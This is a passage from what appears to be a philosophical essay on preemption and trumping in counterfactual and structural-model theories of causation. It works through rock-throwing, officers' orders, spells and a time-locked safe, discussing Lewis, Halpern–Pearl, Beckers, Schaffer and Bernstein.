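If we fix BT at 1, the equations become BH = ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH. These are the assassins' equations, with a hit in place of each shot. For the modified definition, late preemption is therefore the same problem as early preemption, and it does not matter when the backup stops. Lewis's chain fails because his recipe holds only the past fixed, and at every moment before the shattering Billy's rock is on its way. It would help to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle, but that fact is settled only when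 Suzy's rock breaks the bottle. Halpern's definition lets us hold it fixed anyway.

The drawback of this freedom is that it allows implausible suppositions. In the third row of the table, Suzy does not throw, Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle, and his rock does not hit it, though nothing in the story could stop it. This is stranger than the second assassin holding his fire for no reason, since people do sometimes decide not to shoot. The original definition allowed the more natural supposition that Billy had not thrown, but the modified one forbids it because he did throw.

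If the tester supposes instead that Suzy did not throw, only the extra clause in the original definition keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause. That clause requires the bottle to shatter with Billy still throwing, even when the tester puts any of the facts along his route back to their actual values. Putting BH back to 0 leaves the bottle whole, so his throw fails the requirement.

The normality condition that Halpern and Hitchcock added for the bodyguards may also cause trouble here. A well-aimed rock that fails to hit the bottle in front of it is less normal than what actually happened, so a strict ranking could rule out Suzy's throw as a cause. A ranking based only on what people do, not on what rocks do, would avoid this, but that choice would need a justification.

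### Does the model assume its answer?

Halpern and Pearl conclude from the two extra variables that any model that distinguishes a cause from a backup must contain a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause. They compare this to evidence in court. To prove that one gunman's shot killed the victim and the other's did not, a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left, whereas the second gunman's would have entered from the right. The time of death could also serve as evidence if the second shot would have killed the victim a few seconds later.

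Halpern and Pearl themselves raise the obvious objection that adding SH and BH seems to write the desired answer into the model before the test begins. The equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH makes Suzy's hit prevent Billy's, but his rock really fails to hit an intact bottle because the bottle has already shattered. The equation also applies only where Suzy's rock arrives first. If Billy's had arrived first, the modeller would have had to make his hit prevent hers.

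Their reply is a model with times in it, simplified from one of Pearl's. Let t₁ be the time of Suzy's throw, t₂ the time of Billy's, and t₃ the time at which someone finds the bottle shattered. At each time tᵢ, Tᵢ is 1 if someone throws, Hᵢ is 1 if a rock hits the bottle, and BSᵢ is 1 if the bottle is in pieces. Two rules hold at every time:

Hᵢ = Tᵢ ∧ ¬BSᵢ₋₁
BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ ∨ Hᵢ

A rock hits the bottle if someone throws it and the bottle was still whole. The bottle is in pieces if it was before or if a rock has just hit it. In this case, T₁ = ST = 1, T₂ = BT = 1 and T₃ = 0, and the bottle starts out whole, so BS₀ = 0.

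| Intervention | H₁ | BS₁ | H₂ | BS₂ | BS₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, with H₂ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suzy's throw is a cause of BS₃ = 1, because the bottle survives when we remove her throw and hold H₂ at its actual value. Halpern and Pearl get the same result from their original definition by supposing that Billy did not throw. Billy's throw is not a cause under either definition. If we add a variable for Joe's cocktail that is 1 exactly when BS₃ is 1, Suzy's throw is also a cause of that variable being 1, as the third row shows.

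The table also shows why Lewis has no chain of dependence to use. The bottle is in pieces at t₁ because of Suzy, but whether it is in pieces at t₂ does not depend on whether it was in pieces at t₁, because Billy's rock would have hit it if it had still been whole.

This answers most of the objection. The two rules do not mention Suzy or Billy, and the shattered bottle now stops the backup. The only facts specific to the case are who threw and when, and if we swap the times, the same rules make Billy the cause. The model treats each throw and its hit as simultaneous, but a faster rock thrown second might arrive first, so in general the times have to be those at which the rocks reach the bottle. An investigator could still find out those times without first deciding who caused the damage.

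The answer depends on including the intermediate times, however. A model with only the two throws and the final state of the bottle is not false, but it treats Suzy and Billy alike. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give different causes. They think this is reasonable, because people who argue about causes, in court and elsewhere, are often arguing about which description of the events is better. Anyone applying a no-harm rule therefore needs a record of something that happened between the acts and the damage, as well as records of who acted and what was damaged.

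### Which backups may be ignored

All these repairs set the backup aside. Lewis's second scene leaves Billy out, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition keeps his rock from hitting. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, observes that the debate has concentrated on how to ignore a backup and has given almost no attention to why anyone should ignore one that was actually there.

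Beckers begins with the second question. Statements about causes help people to learn the structure of a causal model and to describe it to others. The model we have may be only the simplest one that fits the evidence so far, so a careful person should also consider some looser models in which fewer things affect one another. In Beckers's models an equation can allow several values for a variable instead of fixing one. If we remove Billy's hit from the equation for the shattering, for instance, we get

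BS = 1 if SH = 1; otherwise BS may be 0 or 1

Modellers draw an arrow from one variable to another when the first appears in the second's equation, so this change deletes the arrow from BH to BS. Beckers allows a deletion only if it meets three conditions.

- It must remove every route from the first variable to the second, including indirect ones.
- It must not remove any counterfactual dependence that held in the actual case.
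- It must add as few new dependences as possible, given the arrows that remain.

An event is then a cause if, in at least one model simplified in this way, the outcome *might* have been different without it.

Deleting the arrow from BH to BS meets the conditions. Under the new equation, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. We can't delete the arrow from SH to BS by itself, because Suzy's hit would still affect the bottle through Billy's. Nor can we delete the arrow from SH to BH, because Billy's rock would have hit if hers had not, and the deletion would remove that dependence. The only other arrow we can delete is the one from Billy's throw to his hit. Each permitted deletion leaves his throw with no path to the bottle, so none can make it a cause.

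On this account, we only have to allow some doubt about whether Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, without imagining that a well-aimed rock mysteriously misses. Beckers suggests that causation is counterfactual dependence after all, if we take a very broad view of what is possible.

In Hall's story, though, we know that Billy's aim was perfect, and we still say that Suzy broke the bottle. Beckers gives a good reason for people who are learning how things work to ignore backups. It is less clear that this reason applies to a court deciding who should pay for the bottle, when it has been proved beyond doubt that the backup would have succeeded.

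Beckers also gives an example in which adding a variable produces the wrong result. Suppose that Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Nobody would call her failure to throw a cause. Beckers's previous definition did not count it as one until the model included a variable SA for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, with SH = ST ∧ SA. The added detail is obviously true, since she can hit the bottle only if her aim is good, but it made her failure to throw a cause. The new definition avoids this result. Halpern and Pearl's lesson was that a model can have too few variables, and this example shows that a definition may also have to give the right result when harmless variables are added.

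### Many bottles at once

Applying the modified definition to one bottle takes a few lines, but the work grows quickly in larger models. The tester has to find a set of facts that reveals the dependence when held fixed, and each extra variable doubles the number of sets to try. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, from September 2026, replaces this search with random sampling. Its method, *probabilistic causal impact*, repeatedly picks some candidate causes to change and some other facts to hold at their actual values. In the version compared with Halpern's definition, a candidate's score is the proportion of its trials in which the outcome changes.

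If we give every combination the same weight, we can work out the scores for one bottle by hand. The table shows what happens to the bottle in each combination.

| Throws removed | Nothing held | BH held at 0 | SH held at 1 | Both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's | Shatters | Survives | Shatters | Shatters |
| Billy's | Shatters | Shatters | Shatters | Shatters |
| Both | Survives | Survives | Shatters | Shatters |

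Eight of the twelve combinations remove Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives in three of them, so her score is 3/8. Eight remove Billy's, and the bottle survives in two, both of which also remove Suzy's, so his score is 2/8. The scores differ only because of the one combination in which we remove her throw alone and hold BH at 0. If we never held facts fixed, only the first column would remain, and each would score 1/2.

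The framework includes a proof that, under certain conditions, every cause on Halpern's definition gets a positive score. A non-cause can also get a positive score, as Billy does, because a set of candidates can change the outcome even when one of its members is unnecessary. The test on bottles therefore compares the two throwers' scores instead of checking whether each is above zero.

That test copies the bottle example many times. Each bottle has two possible throwers and two variables for the hits, and the final outcome requires every bottle to break. An exact search through all the combinations exceeded the 60-minute limit at four bottles, or 17 variables, where it had 65,025 pairs of candidate causes and facts held fixed to check. Within the same limit, the sampling method reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings. It named the right thrower more than 85 per cent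 of the time up to 73–89 variables according to the detailed results, or up to about 60 according to the framework's overview.

With the same number of samples, holding facts fixed raised the method's average accuracy from 86.1 to 94.1 per cent, and it improved accuracy at 22 of the 26 sizes compared. With a single bottle and no facts held fixed, the method was right only about 67 per cent of the time. One bottle can break in three ways: Suzy alone throws, Billy alone throws, or both do. A method that got the first two right and failed whenever there was a backup would be right in two cases out of three, which matches the result.

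The same arithmetic makes the 85 per cent figure less impressive than it looks. If the three cases are equally common, only a third of the bottles involve preemption. A method that made all its mistakes on preemption cases could get almost half of them wrong and still score 85 per cent.

A second test used a model with a numerical outcome, in which one factor contributes only when a gate is open. The factor's score was too small to distinguish from random error when the gate was closed, and above that level when it was open. These were among ten reported checks that the method passed. It fell short on two others, including a direct test of whether the factor's score rose when the gate opened. The results show that the method can ignore a route that is switched off. But the closed-off factor was not a backup for the same outcome, as Billy was, so the bottle example is the better test of preemption.

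Even there, the equations are written so that the first thrower's action blocks the second thrower's hit. The method can compute the consequences at a much larger scale than an exact search can, but the modeler still has to find out whose rock would get there first.

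## Two spells and two officers: a backup that runs its full course

At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog. At six that evening Morgana casts a spell to do the same, and at midnight the prince turns into a frog. By a law of magic, what happens at midnight matches the first spell of the day, so Merlin's spell is the cause and Morgana's is only a backup. Schaffer (2000), in *Trumping Preemption*, used this story to argue that counterfactual theories of causation still could not handle preemption.

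Bas van Fraassen supplied an example without magic. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both and advance. They know that they must obey the superior officer if the orders conflict, so according to *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2000), they advance because the major told them to, not because the sergeant did.

In the earlier cases, something stopped the backup. The second assassin held his fire, and Billy's rock arrived after the bottle had broken. In these cases, though, Morgana finishes her spell, and the soldiers hear the sergeant's order as clearly as the major's. Lewis had believed that preemption always worked by "cutting", in which something interrupts the backup's route to the outcome, but these cases changed his mind.

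Lewis admitted that the soldiers might be a case of cutting after all. Perhaps hearing the major blocks the sergeant's signal somewhere in a soldier's brain. Lewis thought that since nobody knows whether this happens, preemption without cutting must at least be possible. That is a weak argument, because something can be possible for all we know and still turn out to be impossible. The spells are a better example, because in the longer version of *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis stipulates that a spell causes its effect at midnight with no intermediate steps, which leaves nothing to interrupt. Collins defends using such a fanciful story on the grounds that, for all we know, some real causes work this way. Philosophers still dispute whether trumping is a separate kind of preemption.

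### Too few causes or too many

Neither officer's order passes the but-for test if the alternative is silence, since the soldiers would have advanced on the other's order.

Lewis's causal chains do not help. No event between noon and midnight links Merlin's spell to the frog. Many events occur between the major's shout and the advance, but none completes a chain. If the event belongs only to the major's order, such as the soldiers' hearing him, they would have advanced without it because they also heard the sergeant. If it comes later, such as a soldier's decision to advance, the sergeant's order would have produced it anyway.

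Suzy's rock broke the bottle a moment sooner than Billy's would have, but the backups in these two cases would have produced the same outcome at the same time. Without Merlin's spell, the prince would still have become the same frog at midnight, and without the major's order, the soldiers would have set off at the same moment and in the same direction. So neither the spell nor the order counts as a cause, even if we treat the outcome as fragile or adopt L.A. Paul's rule, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

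The quasi-dependence test, which keeps the same process but removes the backup, has the opposite fault. Without the major, the sergeant shouts, the soldiers hear him and advance, and their advance depends on his order. Unlike Billy's throw, the sergeant's order did everything in the real scene that it does in this one, so the real advance quasi-depends on it. It also quasi-depends on the major's order, so the test counts both officers as causes.

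Lewis now called quasi-dependence "a bad idea". He also began to doubt the assumption behind it, that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. The spells show what is wrong with that assumption, since whether Morgana's spell is the second of the day depends on what Merlin did at noon and not on anything in her spell.

### Varying the order

Lewis built his new theory by loosening Paul's rule in steps. He saw no reason to treat delaying an outcome differently from hastening it, so he counted delays too. He then questioned why only timing should matter, and added differences in how the outcome happens. This version still compares the actual outcome only with what would have happened without the cause, so it fails to count the major's order as a cause. Lewis's last step was to also consider other forms the cause could have taken.

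An *alteration* of an event is a version of it, or a similar event, specified so exactly that any change in its time or manner would make it a different alteration. Lewis deliberately does not say which alterations are versions of the same event, because he thinks people have never settled how much an event can change before it becomes another one. He then defines influence as follows. Event c influences a distinct event e if and only if

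- there is a substantial range c₁, c₂, … of different, not-too-distant alterations of c, including the actual one, and
- there is a range e₁, e₂, … of alterations of e, at least some of which differ, such that if c₁ had occurred, e₁ would have occurred, if c₂ had occurred, e₂ would have occurred, and so on.

To apply this to the officers, we vary one order while holding the other fixed.

| Major's order | Sergeant's order | What the soldiers do |
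|---|---|---|
| Advance | Advance | Advance |
| Retreat | Advance | Retreat |
| Take cover | Advance | Take cover |
| Advance | Retreat | Advance |
| Advance | Take cover | Advance |

The soldiers' action changes with the major's order and not with the sergeant's, so only the major influences it. The same is true of the magicians. In Collins's example, if Merlin had cast a spell to turn the prince into a possum, the prince would have become a possum, but a possum spell from Morgana at six would have changed nothing.

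The influence account also handles the rock-throwing case. If Suzy had aimed at the neck of the bottle or thrown a heavier rock, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference, apart from the very slight gravitational pull of his rock on Suzy's. Lewis thinks we may ignore this pull, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. Influence comes in degrees, and Suzy's throw has far more of it than Billy's.

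Lewis still needs chains in his theory, and he uses an example by Harry Frankfurt to show why. A neuroscientist wants a man called Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do what she wants, and leaves him alone, but she would have taken control if the reading had been different. Jones's initial brain state does not influence his behaviour, because every alteration of it leads to the same behaviour. But the initial state does influence his brain state just after she decides not to intervene, and that later state influences what he does. Lewis therefore defines causation as a chain of influence. This makes causation transitive again, and he continued to accept conclusions like the one about the boulder and the hiker.

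### Objections to influence

The backups have some influence too, if we allow large enough changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Billy had thrown early enough for his rock to arrive first, the time and manner of the shattering would have depended on his throw. Similarly, the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant if he had shouted a different order before the major spoke. Lewis has to say that these alterations are too distant to count.

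Jovanović, in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, gives a charitable account of how the limit might work. On this account, a cause is more delicately connected to its effect than a backup is, so we can always find a change that is large enough to matter when made to the cause but too small to matter when made to the backup. This works well for the rocks, where a slight change in Suzy's aim is enough. It is less convincing for the officers. To change what the soldiers do, the major must give a different order, while the sergeant must both give a different order and give it a second or two earlier. If replacing "Advance!" with "Retreat!" is a small enough change to count, it is hard to see why also giving the order a second or two earlier should make the change too large, except that this gives the desired answer.

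A second objection is that too many things count as causes if influence is enough for causation. In the encyclopedia's version of Bennett's forest fire, rain in December delays the fire from January to February. The rain affects when, where and how fast the forest burns, so it influences the fire and counts as one of its causes, not just a cause of the delay. Lewis accepts that delaying an event can be a way of causing it. He suggests that people resist this because the rain also prevented an earlier fire, and they assume that something that prevents a fire cannot also cause one.

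Influence comes in degrees, but that doesn't help much here, because slightly heavier rain might change the time of the fire by days, whereas a slightly harder throw changes the time of the shattering by a fraction of a second. This would be a serious problem for a no-harm rule, because a doctor whose treatment gives a dying patient another month affects when and how the patient dies, and would therefore be a cause of the death.

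The theory also leaves out some causes. Collins supposes that Merlin knows only the prince-to-frog spell and can cast it only at noon, so there is no range of alterations to consider. If he doesn't cast it, Morgana's spell produces the same frog at the same time. Merlin's spell no longer influences what happens to the prince, but it is still the cause because it is the first spell of the day.

Schaffer proposed a similar counterexample without magic. Pam has a single button, which works only at the moment she presses it, and pressing it electrocutes Vic. Bob watches from another room with a large switchboard, ready to electrocute Vic at the same time and in the same way if she fails. Nothing Pam could do with her button would make any difference to Vic. Noordhof replied on Lewis's behalf in *In defence of influence?*, and Jovanović agrees with him that the theory can handle this case. Bob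 decides by checking the signal in Pam's wire, and after that he is no longer a threat. Pam's pressing the button influences whether there is a signal, and the signal further along the wire influences the electrocution, so a chain of influence connects her action to the electrocution. The first step has only two alternatives, a signal or no signal, but Jovanović argues that this is enough because the definition requires only that some of the alterations differ.

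Jovanović thinks another case, which Ned Hall published and credited to Stephen Yablo, does refute the theory. Suzy throws an ordinary rock at a bottle while Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, a computer and a very fast propulsion system. It is programmed to make sure the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock does nothing. If her throw had differed at all, the Smart Rock would have acted to produce the same shattering, so her throw has no direct influence on it. There is no chain of influence either, because the Smart Rock keeps monitoring until the bottle breaks. There is never a moment, as there was with Bob, when the backup has stopped but the outcome has not yet happened.

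One might object that any device needs time to react, so just before the impact the Smart Rock could no longer intervene. Jovanović replies that this limit comes from physics, while a definition of causation should also work under different physical laws. That is a fair defence of the counterexample, but the objection is stronger for real backup systems. They all have reaction times, so Lewis could find his chain in the last few milliseconds.

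### Advance, retreat or say nothing

Suppose that each officer can only order an advance or stay silent. Let M be 1 if the major gives the order, S be 1 if the sergeant does, and A be 1 if the soldiers advance. Then

A = M ∨ S

This is the same equation as for the forest fire and the simplest model of the bottle, so the case looks exactly like symmetric overdetermination. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the two orders together are the cause, and each order is only part of it. The major's rank matters only when the officers disagree, which they can't do in this model, so it does not appear in the equation.

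Now suppose that each can also order a retreat. M, S and A are 1 for an advance and −1 for a retreat, and 0 means that an officer says nothing or the soldiers do nothing. The equation becomes

A = M if M ≠ 0; otherwise A = S

| Intervention | M | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M ← −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| S ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S ← −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

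The third row shows that the major's order is a cause. It is even an ordinary but-for cause, because the test requires only that *some* alternative would have prevented the advance, and we did not have to hold anything fixed. The sergeant's order is not a cause, because the soldiers advance whatever he says as long as M is 1. It is not part of a cause either, because the major's order is enough by itself.

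*What caused what?* (2017) reports the same result for orders to "shoot" or "halt". Its own measure, which is based on the smallest set of variables sufficient for the outcome, also identifies only the major as a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition count the sergeant's order as a cause too, because they allow the tester to suppose that the major was silent, in which case the soldiers obey the sergeant.

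Halpern and Pearl were willing to accept this. Both orders are causes of the advance in what they call the most obvious model, which has the same three options. They say their intuition "does not completely agree" with Schaffer and Lewis's.

The modified definition agrees with Schaffer and Lewis, but for a questionable reason. Suppose the major had said nothing and the soldiers had advanced on the sergeant's order alone. M is now 0, and setting it to −1 would still turn the advance into a retreat, so the major's silence is a but-for cause of the advance. That may be reasonable to say of a commander who stands by. But it means that his order, like his silence, passes the test because he could have stopped the advance, so passing it does not show that the soldiers were acting on his order.

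We can see this by taking away the major's power to stop the soldiers. Suppose he is on a distant hill with one green flare, which means "advance", and the soldiers give a flare priority over anything the sergeant shouts. He fires it just as the sergeant gives the same order. The soldiers still follow the same rule of obedience, but the major now has just two options, firing the flare or not, and the modified definition counts his signal only as part of a cause, together with the sergeant's order. Merlin with only one spell is in the same position. Influence and the modified definition fail here because both depend on whether the major or Merlin could have done something else that would have changed the outcome.

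The choice of alternatives also matters in practice. A court would normally compare the major's order with his saying nothing (the second row of the table), and the order would then fail the but-for test. A lawyer who wanted the opposite result would ask what would have happened if the major had ordered a retreat.

Unused options can affect the older versions of the definition in a different way. Halpern gives an example from Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and only A's voters are causes of the victory. If a third candidate, C, is on the ballot but gets no votes, B's voters become causes of A's victory too. The tester can suppose that eight of A's voters chose C, which leaves A with nine votes and C with eight, so a switch by one of B's voters to C would produce a tie. The modified definition avoids this result because it does not let the tester move those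 eight votes, although it is still sensitive to unused options in another way in the major's case.

### The sergeant's "effective" order

Halpern and Pearl can also get the result that Schaffer and Lewis want, by adding a variable SE for the sergeant's effective order. If the major says nothing, SE equals S. If the major gives any order, SE is 0. With only two options for each officer, the equations are

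SE = S ∧ ¬M
A = M ∨ SE

These are the same equations as for the two rocks, with SE replacing Billy's hit. If we remove the major's order and hold SE at its actual value of 0, the soldiers do not advance. His order is therefore a cause under the modified definition, even when his only alternative is silence. The sergeant's order is not, because the advance does not depend on it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. It is not a cause under the original definition either, since setting SE back to 0 while the major is silent stops the advance. Halpern and Pearl treat the spells in the same way, with variables for whether each magician's spell is effective.

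It is hard to say what SE stands for. To show that the major's order is a cause, we have to imagine that he is silent, the sergeant shouts "Advance!" and the soldiers do nothing. Halpern and Pearl describe this as some perceived interference from the major even though he is silent. If there is a block in the soldiers' brains, SE describes it, and someone could in principle check for it. But Lewis's point was that there might be no such block. Halpern and Pearl reply that their framework cannot represent trumping without specifying how it takes place.

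That demand is reasonable for the soldiers but not for the magicians, where we stipulate that there is no mechanism. Defining "effective" as "first of the day" doesn't help. If Merlin casts no spell, Morgana's is the first of the day, and we cannot consistently hold fixed that it isn't, whereas Billy's rock could at least conceivably have missed.

Yablo tried to get round this by holding a different fact fixed, that nobody casts a spell before Merlin does. If this is still true when we remove Merlin's spell, then nobody casts any spell, and the prince remains a prince. Collins objects that this fact is really the either-or statement that either Merlin casts the first spell or nobody casts one. If we may hold such statements fixed, anything can be made to depend on anything. Suppose Billy breaks a bottle with a rock while a leaf falls from a distant tree. Then either Billy threw his rock or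 the leaf did not fall. If we hold this fixed and remove the leaf's fall, nothing requires Billy to throw, and the bottle can be said to depend on the leaf. Causal models avoid this problem because the tester can hold fixed only the variables the modeller has included, but the modeller still has to decide which ones to include.

Halpern shows how much that decision can matter. In his forest-fire example, lightning and a match are each enough to burn the forest, and both contribute. Suppose we add a variable B for the match burning the forest without lightning, so that B = ¬L ∧ MD and FF = L ∨ B. The lightning is now the only cause, and the match is not even part of one. These are the same equations as for the officers. Halpern regards this result as a feature, because including B shows that we care whether the fire was due to lightning. But it also means that an arsonist's lawyer could argue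 that the match was not a cause by adding one true statement about the fire to the model.

The officers' roles can be reversed in the same way. Halpern and Pearl imagine a corporal who obeys the major if the two orders conflict and otherwise pays attention only to the sergeant, perhaps because the sergeant's dialect is clearer. They say that the sergeant, not the major, would then be the cause of the advance. With two options for each officer, we can get this result by giving the major an effective order, ME = M ∧ ¬S, and letting A = S ∨ ME.

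This corporal responds to every possible pair of orders exactly as an ordinary corporal does. Lewis's theory therefore still picks out the major, because it depends only on how the response varies with the orders. If the major can order a retreat, Halpern and Pearl's definition also counts his order as a cause, because a retreat order would have prevented the advance, and all versions of the definition count every but-for cause as a cause. Their definition therefore gives the answer they want about this corporal only if we leave out the order to retreat, the option that identified the major in the first place.

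Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes a "principle of presumption" that would limit the modeller's freedom. Roughly, we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. For the rocks, a video of the impact would be enough. For the officers, the obvious evidence is the rule that soldiers obey the superior officer, but from this we can infer only what the soldiers would have done if the orders had conflicted, not whose order they were following when both officers shouted the same thing.

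## A time-lock safe: is trumping a kind of its own?

It is hard to find out whose order a soldier was following, and a spell that works without intermediate steps leaves nothing to examine. A machine with a rule about which command takes priority is easier to examine. In *A Closer Look at Trumping*, Bernstein describes a remote-controlled safe with a time lock that responds at midnight to the first lock command of the day. Remote control A sends a lock command at six in the morning, remote control B sends another at noon, and the safe locks at midnight.

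Neither command passes the but-for test, since either alone would have locked the safe at the same moment and in the same way. If this is trumping, A's command locked the safe and B's did not, even though both ran to completion. Bernstein argues that once we specify how the safe works, the case is either early preemption or a form of overdetermination.

### What it means for a process to be complete

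Writers on preemption often say that one process runs to completion and another does not, but they rarely define "runs to completion". Bernstein distinguishes several meanings.

- *Continuity completion*: an unbroken chain of actual events leads from the cause to the effect, and each event causes the next.
- *Spatiotemporal completion*: the events in between are next to each other in space and time, with no gaps.
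- *Relational completion*: at every point along the main process, the backup could still produce the effect if the main process failed. In one version, *dependent completion*, the backup monitors the main process. An example is a very fast smart rock that lies on the ground, ready to break a window if an ordinary rock misses.
- *Timely completion*: the process ends exactly when the effect occurs.
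- *Late completion*: the process continues past the effect and ends afterwards.

The smart rock is dependently complete but not continuity complete, because no chain of events leads from it to the broken window. The last two meanings resolve a disagreement about rocks like Billy's. Peter Menzies called the backup process in late preemption complete, while L.A. Paul and Ned Hall called it incomplete. The process is late complete because Billy's rock flies without interruption, but it is not timely complete because the rock has not reached the bottle when the bottle breaks.

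Bernstein uses these terms to restate the standard kinds of case.

| Kind of case | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | Complete | Incomplete |
| Late preemption | Timely complete | Late complete |
| Overdetermination | Timely complete | Timely complete |

For trumping to be a separate kind of preemption, B's command would have to be enough to lock the safe and reach the lock at exactly the right time, yet not be a cause of the locking. Bernstein calls this non-causal timely completion and doubts that it exists.

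### Choosing at once or at midnight

Suppose first that the circuit selects A's command as soon as it arrives. When B's command arrives at noon, the circuit cancels it, and no further events lead from B's command to the bolt. This is early preemption, because A's command has disabled B's command twelve hours before the safe locks.

The same reasoning works if we reverse the rule, so that the safe responds to the latest command of the day and accepts no more than two. A's command is then active from six until noon, when B's command disables it. Again, one process stops the other long before the outcome.

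Bernstein assumes that the disabled command would become active again if the other one failed. But Lewis's causal chain needs a moment when the outcome depends on the main process. If the circuit deletes B's command for good, there is such a moment, because the safe would stay open if A's command vanished from its memory during the afternoon. If B's command is only in reserve, the safe would lock anyway and the chain breaks, as it would if the second assassin were ready to aim again. So a case can count as early preemption on Bernstein's definition even if Lewis's repair doesn't work on it.

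Now suppose the circuit stores both commands, compares their timestamps at midnight and carries out the earlier one. Until midnight, the two processes differ only in when they began. If B's command changed the locking, for instance by adding electrical charge, it would be a cause of how the safe locked. For B's command not to be a cause, the safe must lock in exactly the same way whether it receives one command or two.

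Bernstein, in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination*, explains insensitivity with two burglar alarms. Two rocks hit a window at the same moment and set off an alarm. If the alarm sounds the same however many rocks hit the window, the rocks overdetermine the sound. If it gets louder with the force of the impact, both rocks are needed for that volume and jointly cause it. Only the alarm differs between the two cases. Likewise, B's command makes no difference because of how the safe works, which gives us no reason to think that the command began some special, non-causal process. If the timestamp check broke down and the circuit acted on whatever commands it had, the case would be ordinary overdetermination, and Bernstein concludes that it has the same structure even when the check works.

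The officer cases divide in the same way. In Schaffer's story, the officers stand in front of a corporal, who knows before either of them shouts that the major's order takes priority. Bernstein therefore thinks the sergeant's order has no chance from the start and the case is early preemption. If the officers are out of sight and the soldiers decide whom to obey only after hearing both, the case is late preemption.

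The argument about the late choice is weaker than the one about the early choice. A real circuit has to compare the timestamps before it moves the bolt. B's command gets only as far as the comparison, while A's goes on to the bolt, so one could say that B's process was cut off a few milliseconds before the outcome. Bernstein can avoid this only by treating the comparison as part of the effect. But she criticises an imagined opponent for something similar, counting the electric current that sets off the alarm as part of its sounding. If we apply her standard to the safe, the late choice becomes early preemption too. Trumping is still not a separate kind, but B's command is no longer a cause.

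### One place on a course

Bernstein does not treat the two commands as equal when the choice comes late. In her example, one place remains on a university course. Suzy applies at six in the morning and Billy at noon. At midnight, the registration system checks the timestamps and enrols Suzy. It seems wrong to say that Billy's application filled the place, but Bernstein thinks it also seems wrong to call it irrelevant, since it reached the system and, without Suzy's, would have filled the place at exactly the same time.

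She proposes a middle category, *asymmetric overdetermination*. An event is an asymmetric overdeterminer if

- it belongs to a process that is both spatiotemporally complete and timely complete, and
- it could have produced the effect exactly as it occurred, if something had not stopped its contribution after the process was complete.

Suzy's application makes an actual contribution and Billy's only a counterfactual one, but both are causes. Bernstein calls Billy's "a funny sort of cause". The first condition excludes some backups, such as the second assassin and Billy in the rock-throwing story, because neither completes a process in time.

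Bernstein denies that she has merely renamed trumping. A defender of trumping says Billy's application was not a cause of the place being filled, while Bernstein says it was. This is a real disagreement, but the example gives her little support. Billy did not get the place, so it is odd to say that he helped to fill it. A third student who missed out would complain that Suzy got there first, not that Billy had also applied.

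The example also differs from the safe in a way that may affect our judgement. The safe ends up in the same state whichever command it carries out, but the student who ends up on the course depends on which application is accepted. Suzy's application is an ordinary but-for cause of *Suzy's* being enrolled, and Billy's has nothing to do with that. Her name on the list may be our only reason for being confident that her application filled the place. The safe's final state doesn't show which command it carried out, so it is easier to accept that both commands played some part.

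In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Fischer draws a more general conclusion from trumping and two other difficult cases, dividing the concept of a cause into three (total, path-changing and contributing) rather than adding a kind of overdetermination. Both proposals give up the assumption that there must be a single yes-or-no answer about the backup.

### Does the rule make the difference?

Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, distinguishes preemption, where only one of the two events causes the effect, from overdetermination, where the two are "causally on par". By this standard, trumping is preemption if Merlin's spell is a cause and Morgana's is not, and Schaffer thinks the law of magic makes this clear.

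Bernstein replies that the other kinds of preemption are not distinguished by laws. We can tell early from late preemption by looking at what happened to each process, but the two spells look alike if we ignore the law of magic. She adds that there is no law of nature under which two processes both finish but only one is the cause.

That is a reasonable objection to the spells, but less persuasive about the safe. The safe's rule is part of its machinery, in the wiring or the program, so if we ignore the rule, we ignore part of what happened. Registration systems also do what Bernstein says no law of nature does.

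Schaffer's own account of overdetermination raises a more serious problem for him. In it, he argues that a complete process from one event to another is nearly enough to make the first a cause of the second, and that backups are not causes because something cuts their processes short. But nothing cuts Morgana's spell short, which suggests that it is a cause too. Bernstein credits Hitchcock with noticing that even Schaffer calls the link between a complete process and its effect "causally suggestive". Schaffer could answer that, on the definition he favours, a process is complete only if laws connect its stages, and that no law connects a second spell to the frog. But then Morgana's process is incomplete, and trumping loses the feature that was supposed to set it apart from other kinds of preemption, which is that the backup's process is complete.

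Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also finds "little reason" to regard trumping as preemption. He and Schaffer both think causal statements involve contrasts. In Schaffer's version, these statements have the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". The safe shows how contrasts can count against treating trumping as preemption. Suppose each remote control can also send a command to stay open, and the safe still responds to the first command.

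| Change to one command | Safe at midnight |
|---|---|
| A sends nothing | Locked |
| A sends "stay open" | Open |
| B sends nothing | Locked |
| B sends "stay open" | Locked |

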